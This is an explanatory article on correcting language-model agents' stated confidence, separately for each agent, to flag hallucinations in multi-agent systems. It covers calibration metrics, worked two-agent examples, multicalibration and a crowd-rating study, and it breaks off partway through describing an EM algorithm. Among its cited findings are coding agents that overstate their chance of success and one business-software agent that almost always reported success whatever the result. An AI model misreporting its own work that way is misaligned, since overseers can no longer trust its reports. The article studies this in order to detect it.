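# Agent-specific confidence calibration for detecting hallucinations in multi-agent LLM systems

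## Confidence, calibration and hallucination in systems of several language models

Agent-specific confidence calibration corrects the confidence that language models attach to their answers, with a separate correction for each model. It matters when a program asks several models the same question and has to act on their answers. Suppose the program asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One model answers 1931 and reports a 90% chance of being right, while another answers 1932 and reports 70%. The program can accept the answer with the higher number or pass the question to a person, but it has no good basis for either choice until someone has checked how often the first model is right when it reports 90% and how often the second is right when it reports 70%.

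Each of the two models is an agent. An agent is a language model, or a system built on one, that returns an answer and can state its confidence in that answer. The coordinator is the program, model or person that receives the answers and decides which to use, combine or check. An agent's stated confidence is the probability it reports that its answer is right. Flagging an answer means marking it to be withheld, checked or read by a person. The usual purpose is to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

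The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask it for a number. A language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces, and a coordinator with access to those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. The coordinator can also ask the question ten times and count how often the same answer returns, provided that it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer. Repeated sampling measures something slightly different. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reserve "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread over all possible answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the same model can have good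 token probabilities and poor stated ones, or the reverse. Since downstream programs normally receive only the generated text, the stated number is often the only one of these signals that a coordinator has.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident at that level if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. An agent can be both at different levels. Current models differ considerably in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an OpenAI model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while an Anthropic model was close to calibrated or mildly overconfident, depending on the condition.

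Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, an agent that answers 68% of questions correctly and attaches 68% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But a coordinator that flags answers below 60% confidence will flag none of them, and raising the threshold to 70% will make it flag them all. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain each morning has the same defect. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the point back to statisticians' work on forecasting in the 1980s.

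An agent that always reports the same confidence lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. An agent can discriminate well without being calibrated. One that reports 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is grossly overconfident in its wrong answers, but a coordinator that knew the pattern could catch every error.

### Three measures

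A constructed example shows how the usual measures treat the two properties. An agent answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 48 of the first group and 20 of the second right, so its overall accuracy is 68%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

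ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The expected calibration error in this example is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which of two methods scores better.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

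Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The 100 answers total 20.6, for an average score of 0.206. Lower is better, and an agent gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true probability of being right. The score equals 0.010 for miscalibration plus 0.218 from the overall accuracy, minus 0.022 for the agent's ability to tell easier questions from harder ones.

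AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence (c⁺) than a randomly chosen wrong one (c⁻), with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Pairing each of the 68 right answers with each of the 32 wrong ones gives 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 960 pairs and the same confidence in 976. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance.

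| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (90% and 60%) | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| Constant 68% | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| Corrected to 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |

The constant agent has a lower ECE than the original and the same ECE as the corrected version, but the worst Brier score of the three. AUROC is identical before and after correction because the correction changes the confidence values but not their order. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment for that reason. This is fair when a coordinator has to weigh one agent's 70% against another's 90%, but only the order matters for finding the least reliable tenth of a single agent's answers.

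### Correcting stated confidence

The standard corrections start from a record of past answers. Each answer is listed with its stated confidence and a correctness label, which marks it as right or wrong based on a later check against a test, an answer key or a person's judgment. The analyst uses this record to fit a function that converts stated confidence into corrected confidence, and the coordinator applies the function to new answers.

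Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits a logistic curve. The version for stated probabilities converts a confidence c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), multiplies by a slope a, adds a shift b, and converts the result back to a probability. The analyst picks the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. For the record above, a is about 0.77 and b about −0.31, so the curve maps 90% to 80% and 60% to 50%. It also covers confidence levels that the agent has never used, mapping 75% to about 63%. The method can work from a short record because it estimates only two numbers, but the curve will not fit an agent whose errors follow some other pattern. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst first has to cap it, for example at 99%.

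Histogram binning doesn't assume a particular curve relating confidence to accuracy. It divides the confidence scale into intervals, or bins, and replaces each confidence with the share of past answers in its bin that were right. If 48 of 60 past answers with confidence between 80% and 100% were right, every new answer in that range gets 80%. The corrected value is less reliable when a bin holds few answers. Four right answers out of five also give 80%, but one different verdict would have made it 60% or 100%. By chance, a bin can also get a lower corrected value than the one below it.

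Isotonic regression fits the step function with the smallest squared error against the labels, under the constraint that it never goes down as stated confidence goes up. For example, if an agent got 12 of 20 answers right at 60% stated confidence, 10 of 20 at 70% and 16 of 20 at 80%, accuracy would dip at 70%. The method would then merge the two lower groups into 22 right out of 40, assign 55% to both, and leave the top group at 80%. The number and position of the steps are set by the data, which helps when there are thousands of labels, but with only a few dozen the fit mostly reproduces noise.

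Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the confidence ranking of one agent's answers, and isotonic regression never reverses the order of any two. Neither method can therefore do much to separate that agent's right answers from its wrong ones. But when answers from several agents are ranked together, calibrating each agent separately can change the order.

### Wrong answers and hallucinations

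Checking answers against an answer key shows whether they are correct, but not whether an agent made something up. If the agent that returned 1931 had copied the year from a web page with a misprint, its answer would be wrong even though the agent invented nothing. If the other agent had supported 1932, the correct year, with a newspaper report that never existed, its answer would still count as correct.

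Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call an output a hallucination if it contains a claim that is false in a specified reference world, such as the source document for a summary or the actual web page for a browser agent. They exclude planning errors, where an agent has the facts right but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, where training has rewarded confident answers from a model that may well register its own uncertainty. Excluding incentive errors is hard to reconcile with their formal test, which counts any output containing a false claim, even if that kind of training caused it.

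Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt, so a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1931" does not count. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they audited used a definition of this kind, although 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that papers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty.

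Their experiments tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on factual questions, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They sorted the models' errors by rephrasing each question. If some rephrasing produced the right answer, they classed the error as misapplied knowledge. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as a confabulation. Adding a prompt that invited the model to reply "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%, while errors with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between detectors. Signals based on the model's own words did worst on confabulations, as one would expect, since those answers express no doubt.

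The result comes from only two small models, but it suggests that a coordinator that flags answers by stated confidence will tend to catch hesitant errors and miss invented answers stated with confidence. Correcting the confidence scores does not change this, because a correction lowers the score of every answer stated at 95% by the same amount, whether the answer is sound or invented. Even a well-corrected score of 60% means only that about 40 in 100 such answers will be wrong according to the answer key. It does not measure how many of those 40 are inventions and how many are slips, outdated facts or misread questions.

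### Facts that appear only once

There is also a theoretical limit on what calibration can do about fabrication, because some facts cannot be derived from a rule. A model can learn to tell which of two numbers is larger, but it cannot derive the birthday of someone mentioned only in a single obituary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong.

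Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model trained to match the statistics of its text must produce a certain share of such falsehoods. The argument starts from the fraction of the training data made up of facts that occur exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this fraction is close to the probability that the next fact from the same source will be one that the training data did not contain. A model that reproduces the source's frequencies must therefore give roughly that much probability to statements it has never met. It has no means of telling the true ones among them from the false, and the false are far more numerous, with 364 wrong birthdays for every right one. Hence, roughly:

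hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining (the first stage of training, on raw text). Capital cities appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

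"Calibration" in this theorem compares the probabilities with which a model generates statements with their frequencies in the source text, whereas the coordinator's kind concerns the percentage an agent attaches to an answer. An agent could guess a birthday, state a confidence of 1 in 365 and be perfectly calibrated in the coordinator's sense. It could also decline to answer, and Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment that reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model to concentrate its probability on well-learned facts. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved within the same framework that even a miscalibrated model will, with high probability, hallucinate if it still produces statements from outside its training data.

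Lin and colleagues conclude that calibration alone cannot eliminate fabrication of rare facts. For stated confidence, this is because the correction comes after the agent has answered. If the agent gives a wrong birthday, calibration can lower its confidence from 90% to 20% but cannot supply the right date. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects its output. Low-confidence answers still have to be withheld or checked, at a threshold that depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless check. Good average calibration can also conceal poor calibration on rare facts. If an agent states 90% confidence for both capitals and obscure birthdays, but gets nearly all the capitals right and few of the birthdays, a single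 curve fitted to its record will assign both the same intermediate confidence, which is too low for the capitals and too high for the birthdays.

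## What one shared calibration curve gets wrong: a worked example with two agents

Pooled calibration, which fits one correction to all agents' reports together, can fail in the same way as a single curve for capitals and birthdays. In this constructed example, agents A and B each answered 200 questions and used only two confidence levels.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
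| A | 90% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A | 70% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 50% | 100 | 70 | 30 |

A is overconfident by 30 percentage points at both levels, and B is underconfident by 20. When A reports 70% confidence, it has a 40% chance of being right, while B has a 90% chance at the same reported confidence.

The record has 260 right answers and 140 wrong ones, which make 36,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 9,900 pairs and the same confidence in 13,600. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9,900 + 6,800) / 36,400, or 0.46. That is slightly worse than chance, even though each agent does better than chance on its own answers (0.60 for A and 0.66 for B).

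Suppose a person has time to check 100 answers. If the coordinator flags those with the lowest stated confidence, it picks answers that B gave with 50% confidence, and the person finds 30 errors. Checking 100 random answers would reveal 35 errors on average.

### Pooled and separate corrections

Pooled histogram binning puts both agents' 70% answers in one bin, where 130 of 200 are right, and maps 70% to 65%. Only A uses 90%, which becomes 60%, and only B uses 50%, which becomes 70%. Expected calibration error over all the answers is now zero. But the answers marked 65% still mix A's, of which 40% are right, with B's, of which 90% are right. Binning also reverses the order of the three levels, which raises AUROC, but only to 0.54.

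Pooled isotonic regression cannot reverse the ranking because its curve can never decrease. Accuracy falls from 70% to 65% to 60% as stated confidence rises, so the method merges all three levels and assigns every answer a confidence of 65%. This also gives zero calibration error, but the coordinator cannot use the calibrated confidence to rank answers.

Correcting each agent separately changes A's 90% to 60% and its 70% to 40%, and changes B's 70% to 90% and its 50% to 70%. AUROC rises to 0.72. The 100 answers with the lowest corrected confidence are now the ones A gave with 70% confidence, and 60 of those are wrong.

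| Confidence used for all 400 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors in 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.15 | 0.260 | 0.46 | 30 |
| Pooled binning | 0 | 0.226 | 0.54 | 40 |
| Pooled isotonic regression | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | 35 on average |
| Each agent's overall accuracy | 0 | 0.205 | 0.66 | 50 on average |
| Agent-specific correction | 0 | 0.195 | 0.72 | 60 |

The fourth row assigns 50% to everything A says and 80% to everything B says, regardless of stated confidence, and this achieves most of the improvement. In this example, knowing which agent is more accurate matters more than knowing how to interpret either agent's stated confidence. These two benefits can't be separated in an experiment that compares agent-specific calibration only with a pooled curve. The experiment also needs a baseline that uses each agent's overall accuracy as the confidence for everything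 it says.

The table treats the observed frequencies as the agents' true rates. In a real record, these frequencies are estimates, and the corrections have to be scored on answers not used to fit them.

### Where the gain comes from

A strictly increasing pooled curve f cannot change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence of each right answer compares with that of each wrong answer, and f preserves both order and ties. In the example, pooled Platt scaling with a positive slope would therefore leave AUROC at 0.46, however many labels it was fitted on.

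Pooled binning scored above 0.46 because its curve slopes downward, but no pooled curve of any shape can beat 0.54 here. If confidence levels i and j have Rᵢ and Rⱼ right answers and Wᵢ and Wⱼ wrong ones, ranking i above j puts the right answer first in Rᵢ × Wⱼ pairs, and ranking j above i does so in Rⱼ × Wᵢ pairs. The first number is larger exactly when level i has the higher accuracy. Tying the levels gives the average of the two numbers, so the best order is by accuracy, which is the order binning produced.

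When each agent has its own curve, it helps to sort the pairs by where the two answers came from. Research on fairness did this first, for risk scores applied to different groups of people. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced a measure of how often a score ranks a positive case from one group above a negative case from another, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes the overall figure as an average weighted by the number of pairs. For two agents this becomes:

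AUROC = (N_AA × U_AA + N_BB × U_BB + N_AB × U_AB + N_BA × U_BA) / N

Here N is the total number of pairs, N_AB is the number that match a right answer from A with a wrong answer from B, and U_AB is the share of those pairs in which the right answer ranks higher, with ties counting half.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly, as stated | After agent-specific correction |
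|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | B | 6,400 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A | B | 4,000 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | A | 16,000 | 0.17 | 1 |

The first two rows cannot change as long as each agent's curve is strictly increasing, by the same argument as for the pooled curve. The whole gain therefore comes from comparisons between agents. However, every wrong answer from B now ranks above every right answer from A. The trade is still worthwhile because there are four times as many pairs with a right answer from B and a wrong answer from A, but it penalizes the weaker agent's correct answers. Of the 100 answers the coordinator now flags, 40 are correct answers from A.

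A coordinator that only flags answers can get the same result without correcting the stated confidences, by setting a separate threshold for each agent. Flagging A's answers when f_A(c) is below a threshold t is the same as flagging them when c is below f_A⁻¹(t), the stated confidence that the curve maps to t. In the example, flagging A's answers below 80% and none of B's flags the same 100 answers. The coordinator still needs labeled answers from both agents to choose the thresholds, and it has to choose them again when the person has time for more checks.

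Thresholds are less useful when the agents disagree and the coordinator has to pick an answer. If A answers with 90% confidence and B with 70%, both answers meet their thresholds. The corrected values, 60% for A and 90% for B, favor B, although the true rates may differ on questions where the agents disagree.

### Agents as groups

Statisticians and computer scientists have a general name for calibration that must hold within groups as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination, for scores that predict things like loan repayment or a cancer diagnosis. A score f is multicalibrated if, for every group g in a chosen collection and every value p that the score takes,

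E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p and X is in g] = 0

where X is a case and Y is 1 if the predicted event happens (here, if the answer is right) and 0 otherwise. Ordinary calibration is the special case with one group that contains everything.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They grouped answers by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

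Opposite calibration errors can cancel and go unnoticed if answers aren't split into the right groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were hallucinated, using the benchmark's verdict on each answer as the label. Among computer security answers with topic-calibrated scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so calibration looked nearly perfect. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with topic groups alone.

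The groups can also be agents. In the two-agent example, pooled binning breaks the condition for A's answers at 65%, which are right 40% of the time, and for B's answers at 65%, which are right 90% of the time. The standard algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, selects the combination of group and confidence value with the largest product of the share of answers and the squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy. It replaces that value with the observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small. Here it needs two steps, each of which affects a quarter of the answers and closes a gap of 0.25, lowering the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.25², or about 0.016. The score falls from 0.226 to 0.195, and the result is the same as the agent-specific correction.

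Each answer comes from one agent, so the groups do not overlap, and calibrating each agent separately achieves the same result as multicalibration with a simpler method. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, prefer multicalibration because inputs often belong to several groups at once. A coordinator's groups would overlap if it needed calibrated scores for each agent and also for each topic, since an answer from A about medicine belongs to both A's group and the medicine group.

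Multicalibration across agents does not guarantee that the coordinator uses stated confidence well. Giving all of A's answers 50% and all of B's 80% satisfies the condition. Detommaso and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that the average error be zero within each group. A coordinator can meet it by adding one number to each agent's reports. In this example, subtracting 30 points from A's reports and adding 20 to B's gives the full correction because each agent's error is the same at both confidence levels. One number per agent takes far fewer labels to estimate than a whole curve, but it would fail for an agent that was overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

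Finer groups also leave fewer answers for each estimate, so Detommaso and colleagues warn that multicalibration tends to overfit. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with the usual step-by-step algorithms, extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they add information about the errors that the existing groups lack. If A and B made the same errors at the same confidence levels, separating them would only halve the number of answers used for each correction.

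### A fixed rescaling for every agent

Some multi-agent systems correct confidence without learning from the agents' track records. In ReConcile, an early example, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each answered a question and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. They then read one another's answers and explanations for up to three rounds before a weighted vote. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) found that the models' confidence was almost always high, which made it a poor voting weight, so they used a fixed table to spread the values out.

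| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

The table was the same for all three models and all seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues decided against learning the correction, for example with Platt scaling, because that would have required many labeled answers and they wanted a method that worked with only a few examples. The table reduced expected calibration error but had little effect on the vote. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 79% with the table, 78% with unadjusted confidence and 76% with a simple majority. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 85%, 84% and 83%. The main experiments used 100 questions per benchmark, so one percentage point is about one question.

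A fixed table gives the same weight to a reported confidence whichever agent reports it. Here, A's 90% would get a weight of 0.8 and B's 70% a weight of 0.3. Suppose two agents like B, each right 90% of the time at that level, disagree with one agent like A, which is right 60% of the time. The two would lose by 0.6 to 0.8, whereas with the unadjusted numbers they would have won by 1.4 to 0.9. Widening the gap between high and low confidence helps when high confidence deserves more trust, but it does harm when the most overconfident agent reports the highest numbers.

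### How much real models differ

The example would matter little if real models all erred in the same direction by the same amount. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the models were asked to match each answer to its writer. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

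| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | −27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | +10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | +60 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +65 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 all reported confidence in the high eighties, but Gemini answered correctly about three times as often as the other two. A pooled curve would have to give all three models nearly the same corrected confidence.

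Each model also stayed close to its own usual level. Over four versions of the task, average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% between models, while the standard deviation within a model was only 5 to 13 points. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a much better guide to which model produced it than to whether the answer is right. Confidence correlated positively with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and weakly (0.12). The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so isotonic regression would mostly flatten each of these models' reports to its overall accuracy, leaving the model's identity as the only useful information.

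These numbers come from just three short texts, and the 17-year-old's was unusually formal, which led several models to attribute it to an adult. The size of the gaps is therefore weak evidence about other tasks. However, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences in a broader test, which gave 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost always gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its expected calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction learned from one of these Gemini models would not suit the other, although they come from the same company and generation.

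Coding agents are more alike in that they tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed change and, without being able to run the tests, estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

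Here a pooled correction would remove much of the average error. Subtracting the average gap of about 42 points from every estimate would leave average errors of roughly 4 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 13 for Gemini and 8 for Claude. Separate corrections for each model would remove these remaining errors but do little to improve discrimination, which was weak within each model (AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58). Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01, but the corrected estimates would still do little to help a reviewer find the bad code.

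*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same outcome on two other programming benchmarks. Calibration greatly reduced the Brier score, but the corrected probabilities were hardly better than always stating the benchmark's overall pass rate. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whatever the result. Faulty code produced error messages that the agent could act on, but breaches of company policy usually did not. A correction for this agent can recover only its average success rate.

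### The same agent on different tasks

An agent-specific correction assumes that the agent's errors will stay the same. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Ravikumar gave four models a customer's recent history and asked each for ten recommendations from one of three catalogs, with a confidence for every title: films on MovieLens, toys on Amazon or businesses on Yelp. A title missing from the catalog counted as a hallucination, so these labels come closer to measuring invention than an ordinary answer key does. However, a real film missing from MovieLens would also count.

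Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every combination of model and catalog, while the share of titles that were in the catalog ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films, where at least 97% of their titles were in the catalog, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points. On Yelp, three were underconfident and GPT-OSS-120B was overconfident. Confidence depended mostly on the model, while accuracy depended mostly on the catalog. A correction learned from films would raise every model's confidence and worsen its overconfidence about toys.

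Another language model produced the catalog labels, and Ravikumar checked them against 201 human judgments. The model mislabeled 22% of the Amazon items, but its errors in the two directions nearly canceled, so its overall rate was off by only about one point. That error is far too small to explain the roughly 50-point difference between films and toys.

A coordinator could learn a separate correction for each combination of model and catalog, but that would fix only the averages. Ravikumar tried discarding the recommendations with the lowest confidence, using several thresholds for each combination. This never reduced the hallucination rate by more than 1.65 points, and it raised the rate in 18 of 48 cases. He suspects that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the title existed. If so, the argument about increasing curves implies that recalibration cannot recover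 the missing distinction. Knowing which model made a recommendation can be more useful. On Yelp, 39% of the titles from GPT-OSS-120B were hallucinated, compared with 12% to 14% for the other three models.

Other evidence suggests that calibration depends on the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small open models, describes overconfidence as "task-dependent rather than a single global model property". In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, but expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark and the method. A single correction for the model would have rightly lowered confidence on every benchmark, but often by the wrong amount.

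The wording and timing of the request also matter. When Ravikumar changed the prompt on Yelp to ask specifically about the catalog, Llama 3.3's average confidence rose from 75% to 86%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67% to 53%, even though both models now named more real businesses. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates while the coding agents were still working. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 31 points a quarter of the way through and underconfident by 10 points three quarters of the way through. A correction learned at the first point would have lowered its confidence and made the estimates at the second point worse, even though the model and the 100 tasks were the same.

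## A test on people: 376 raters and 1,200 claims

An experiment on people compared shared and individual corrections, with far more data on each person than a coordinator usually has on an agent. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people rate the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, which produced 451,200 ratings. Each rating was the person's estimate of the probability that a claim was true, so it gave both their answer and their confidence. Someone who rated a claim at 10% was as sure it was false as someone who rated it at 90% was that it was true. The researchers knew which claims were true, and they fitted the corrections on 600 claims and tested them on the other 600.

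### A curve for each person

The individual correction has two parameters per person. For a rating r,

corrected rating = expit(logit(r) / c − b)

where logit converts a probability to log-odds and expit converts it back. The confidence parameter c is above 1 for a person whose ratings are too extreme, and dividing by it moves them toward 50%. The bias parameter b is positive for a person who tends to rate claims too high. The formula is Platt scaling with slope 1/c and shift −b, except that each person has their own slope and shift.

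For example, a person with c = 2 and b = 0.3 might rate a claim at 90%, which has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 2 gives 1.10, subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.80, and converting back gives 69%. The same correction turns this person's 10% into 20%. After correction, their 10% rating is stronger evidence that a claim is false than their 90% rating is that a claim is true, because they say "true" too readily.

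Suppose a person enters ratings at random, so that high ratings are as common on false claims as on true ones. A flat line fits this person's record best, and c becomes very large. At c = 100 and b = 0, a rating of 99% becomes 51% and a rating of 1% becomes 49%. If half of the claims are true, this person's corrected log-odds are close to zero whatever they enter, so adding them to everyone else's barely changes the total. If 60% of the claims were true, the flat line would be at 60%, and the analyst would have to count that base rate once for the whole group instead of once per person.

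Removing such a person's influence can reverse the group's verdict. Suppose the random rater gives a claim 99%, while two well-calibrated people give it 20% and 30%. The average of their log-odds corresponds to 69%, so the group calls the claim true. If the random rater's log-odds are first divided by 100, the average corresponds to 33%, and the group calls the claim false.

### What each step added

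| How the group reached its verdict | Truth labels used | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | None | 62% |
| Majority vote | None | 70% |
| Average of log-odds | None | 77% |
| Average after one group correction | 600 claims | No better than 77% |
| Average after individual corrections | 600 claims | 82% |
| Joint estimation of people and claims | None | 83% |

The majority vote was wrong on about three claims in ten. If 376 people who were each right 62% of the time had made their mistakes independently, the majority would almost never have been wrong, so on many claims most people must have made the same mistake.

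Using the percentages instead of the votes added about seven points, before any correction. Suppose three people rate a claim at 55% and two rate it at 5%. The vote is three to two for "true", but averaging the log-odds gives 26%. Averaging helps if people who give extreme ratings tend to know more than those who stay near 50%, as they apparently did here. In ReConcile, where the chatbots' confidence was nearly always high, the same step gained only one or two points.

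The group correction fitted a single c and b to everyone. Simple algebra shows why it did little for accuracy. If every person has the same parameters, the average corrected log-odds are

(average of logit(r)) / c − b

and the group calls a claim true when this is above zero, which happens when the average uncorrected log-odds are above b × c. The correction can therefore move the cut-off between "true" and "false", but it cannot change how much one person counts relative to another. In the example with the random rater, halving all three people's log-odds lowers the group's 69% to 60%, and the verdict is still wrong.

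With individual parameters, the correction weights each person's log-odds by 1/c, so it can change which side wins. It raised accuracy by about five points, or roughly 30 of the 600 test claims. Chance could plausibly explain a difference that large only if the two methods had disagreed on well over 200 claims.

However, the parameter c is high both for a knowledgeable person who exaggerates and for a person who knows little. The increase from 77% to 82% therefore combines the same two benefits as the example with agents A and B.

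### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Reaching 82% required an answer key for 600 claims. Stinson and colleagues reached about 83% without one by estimating how each person behaves and which claims are true at the same time. This looks circular, because judging the people requires the answers, and finding those requires knowing whom to trust.

Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed the same problem in doctors' records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* shows how to estimate how often each observer makes errors in recording facts about patients when nobody has the true facts. Their model gives each observer a table with a probability for each combination of true answer and recorded answer. Expectation-maximization (EM), which they call "slow but sure", finds the tables that make the observed records most likely.

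Stinson and colleagues adapted this approach to percentages by sorting ratings into five bins. Each person has two histograms, one showing how often they use each bin for true claims and the other showing the same for false claims. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every claim a provisional probability of being true, for example the share of people who rated it above 50%.
2. Estimate everyone's histograms from those probabilities. A claim with an 80% chance of being true counts as 0.8 of a true claim and 0.2 of a false one.
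3. Use the histograms to calculate a new probability for every claim.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If people's errors are independent once the truth of the claim is given, then

odds that the claim is true = prior odds × Π P(person's bin | true) / P(person's bin | false)

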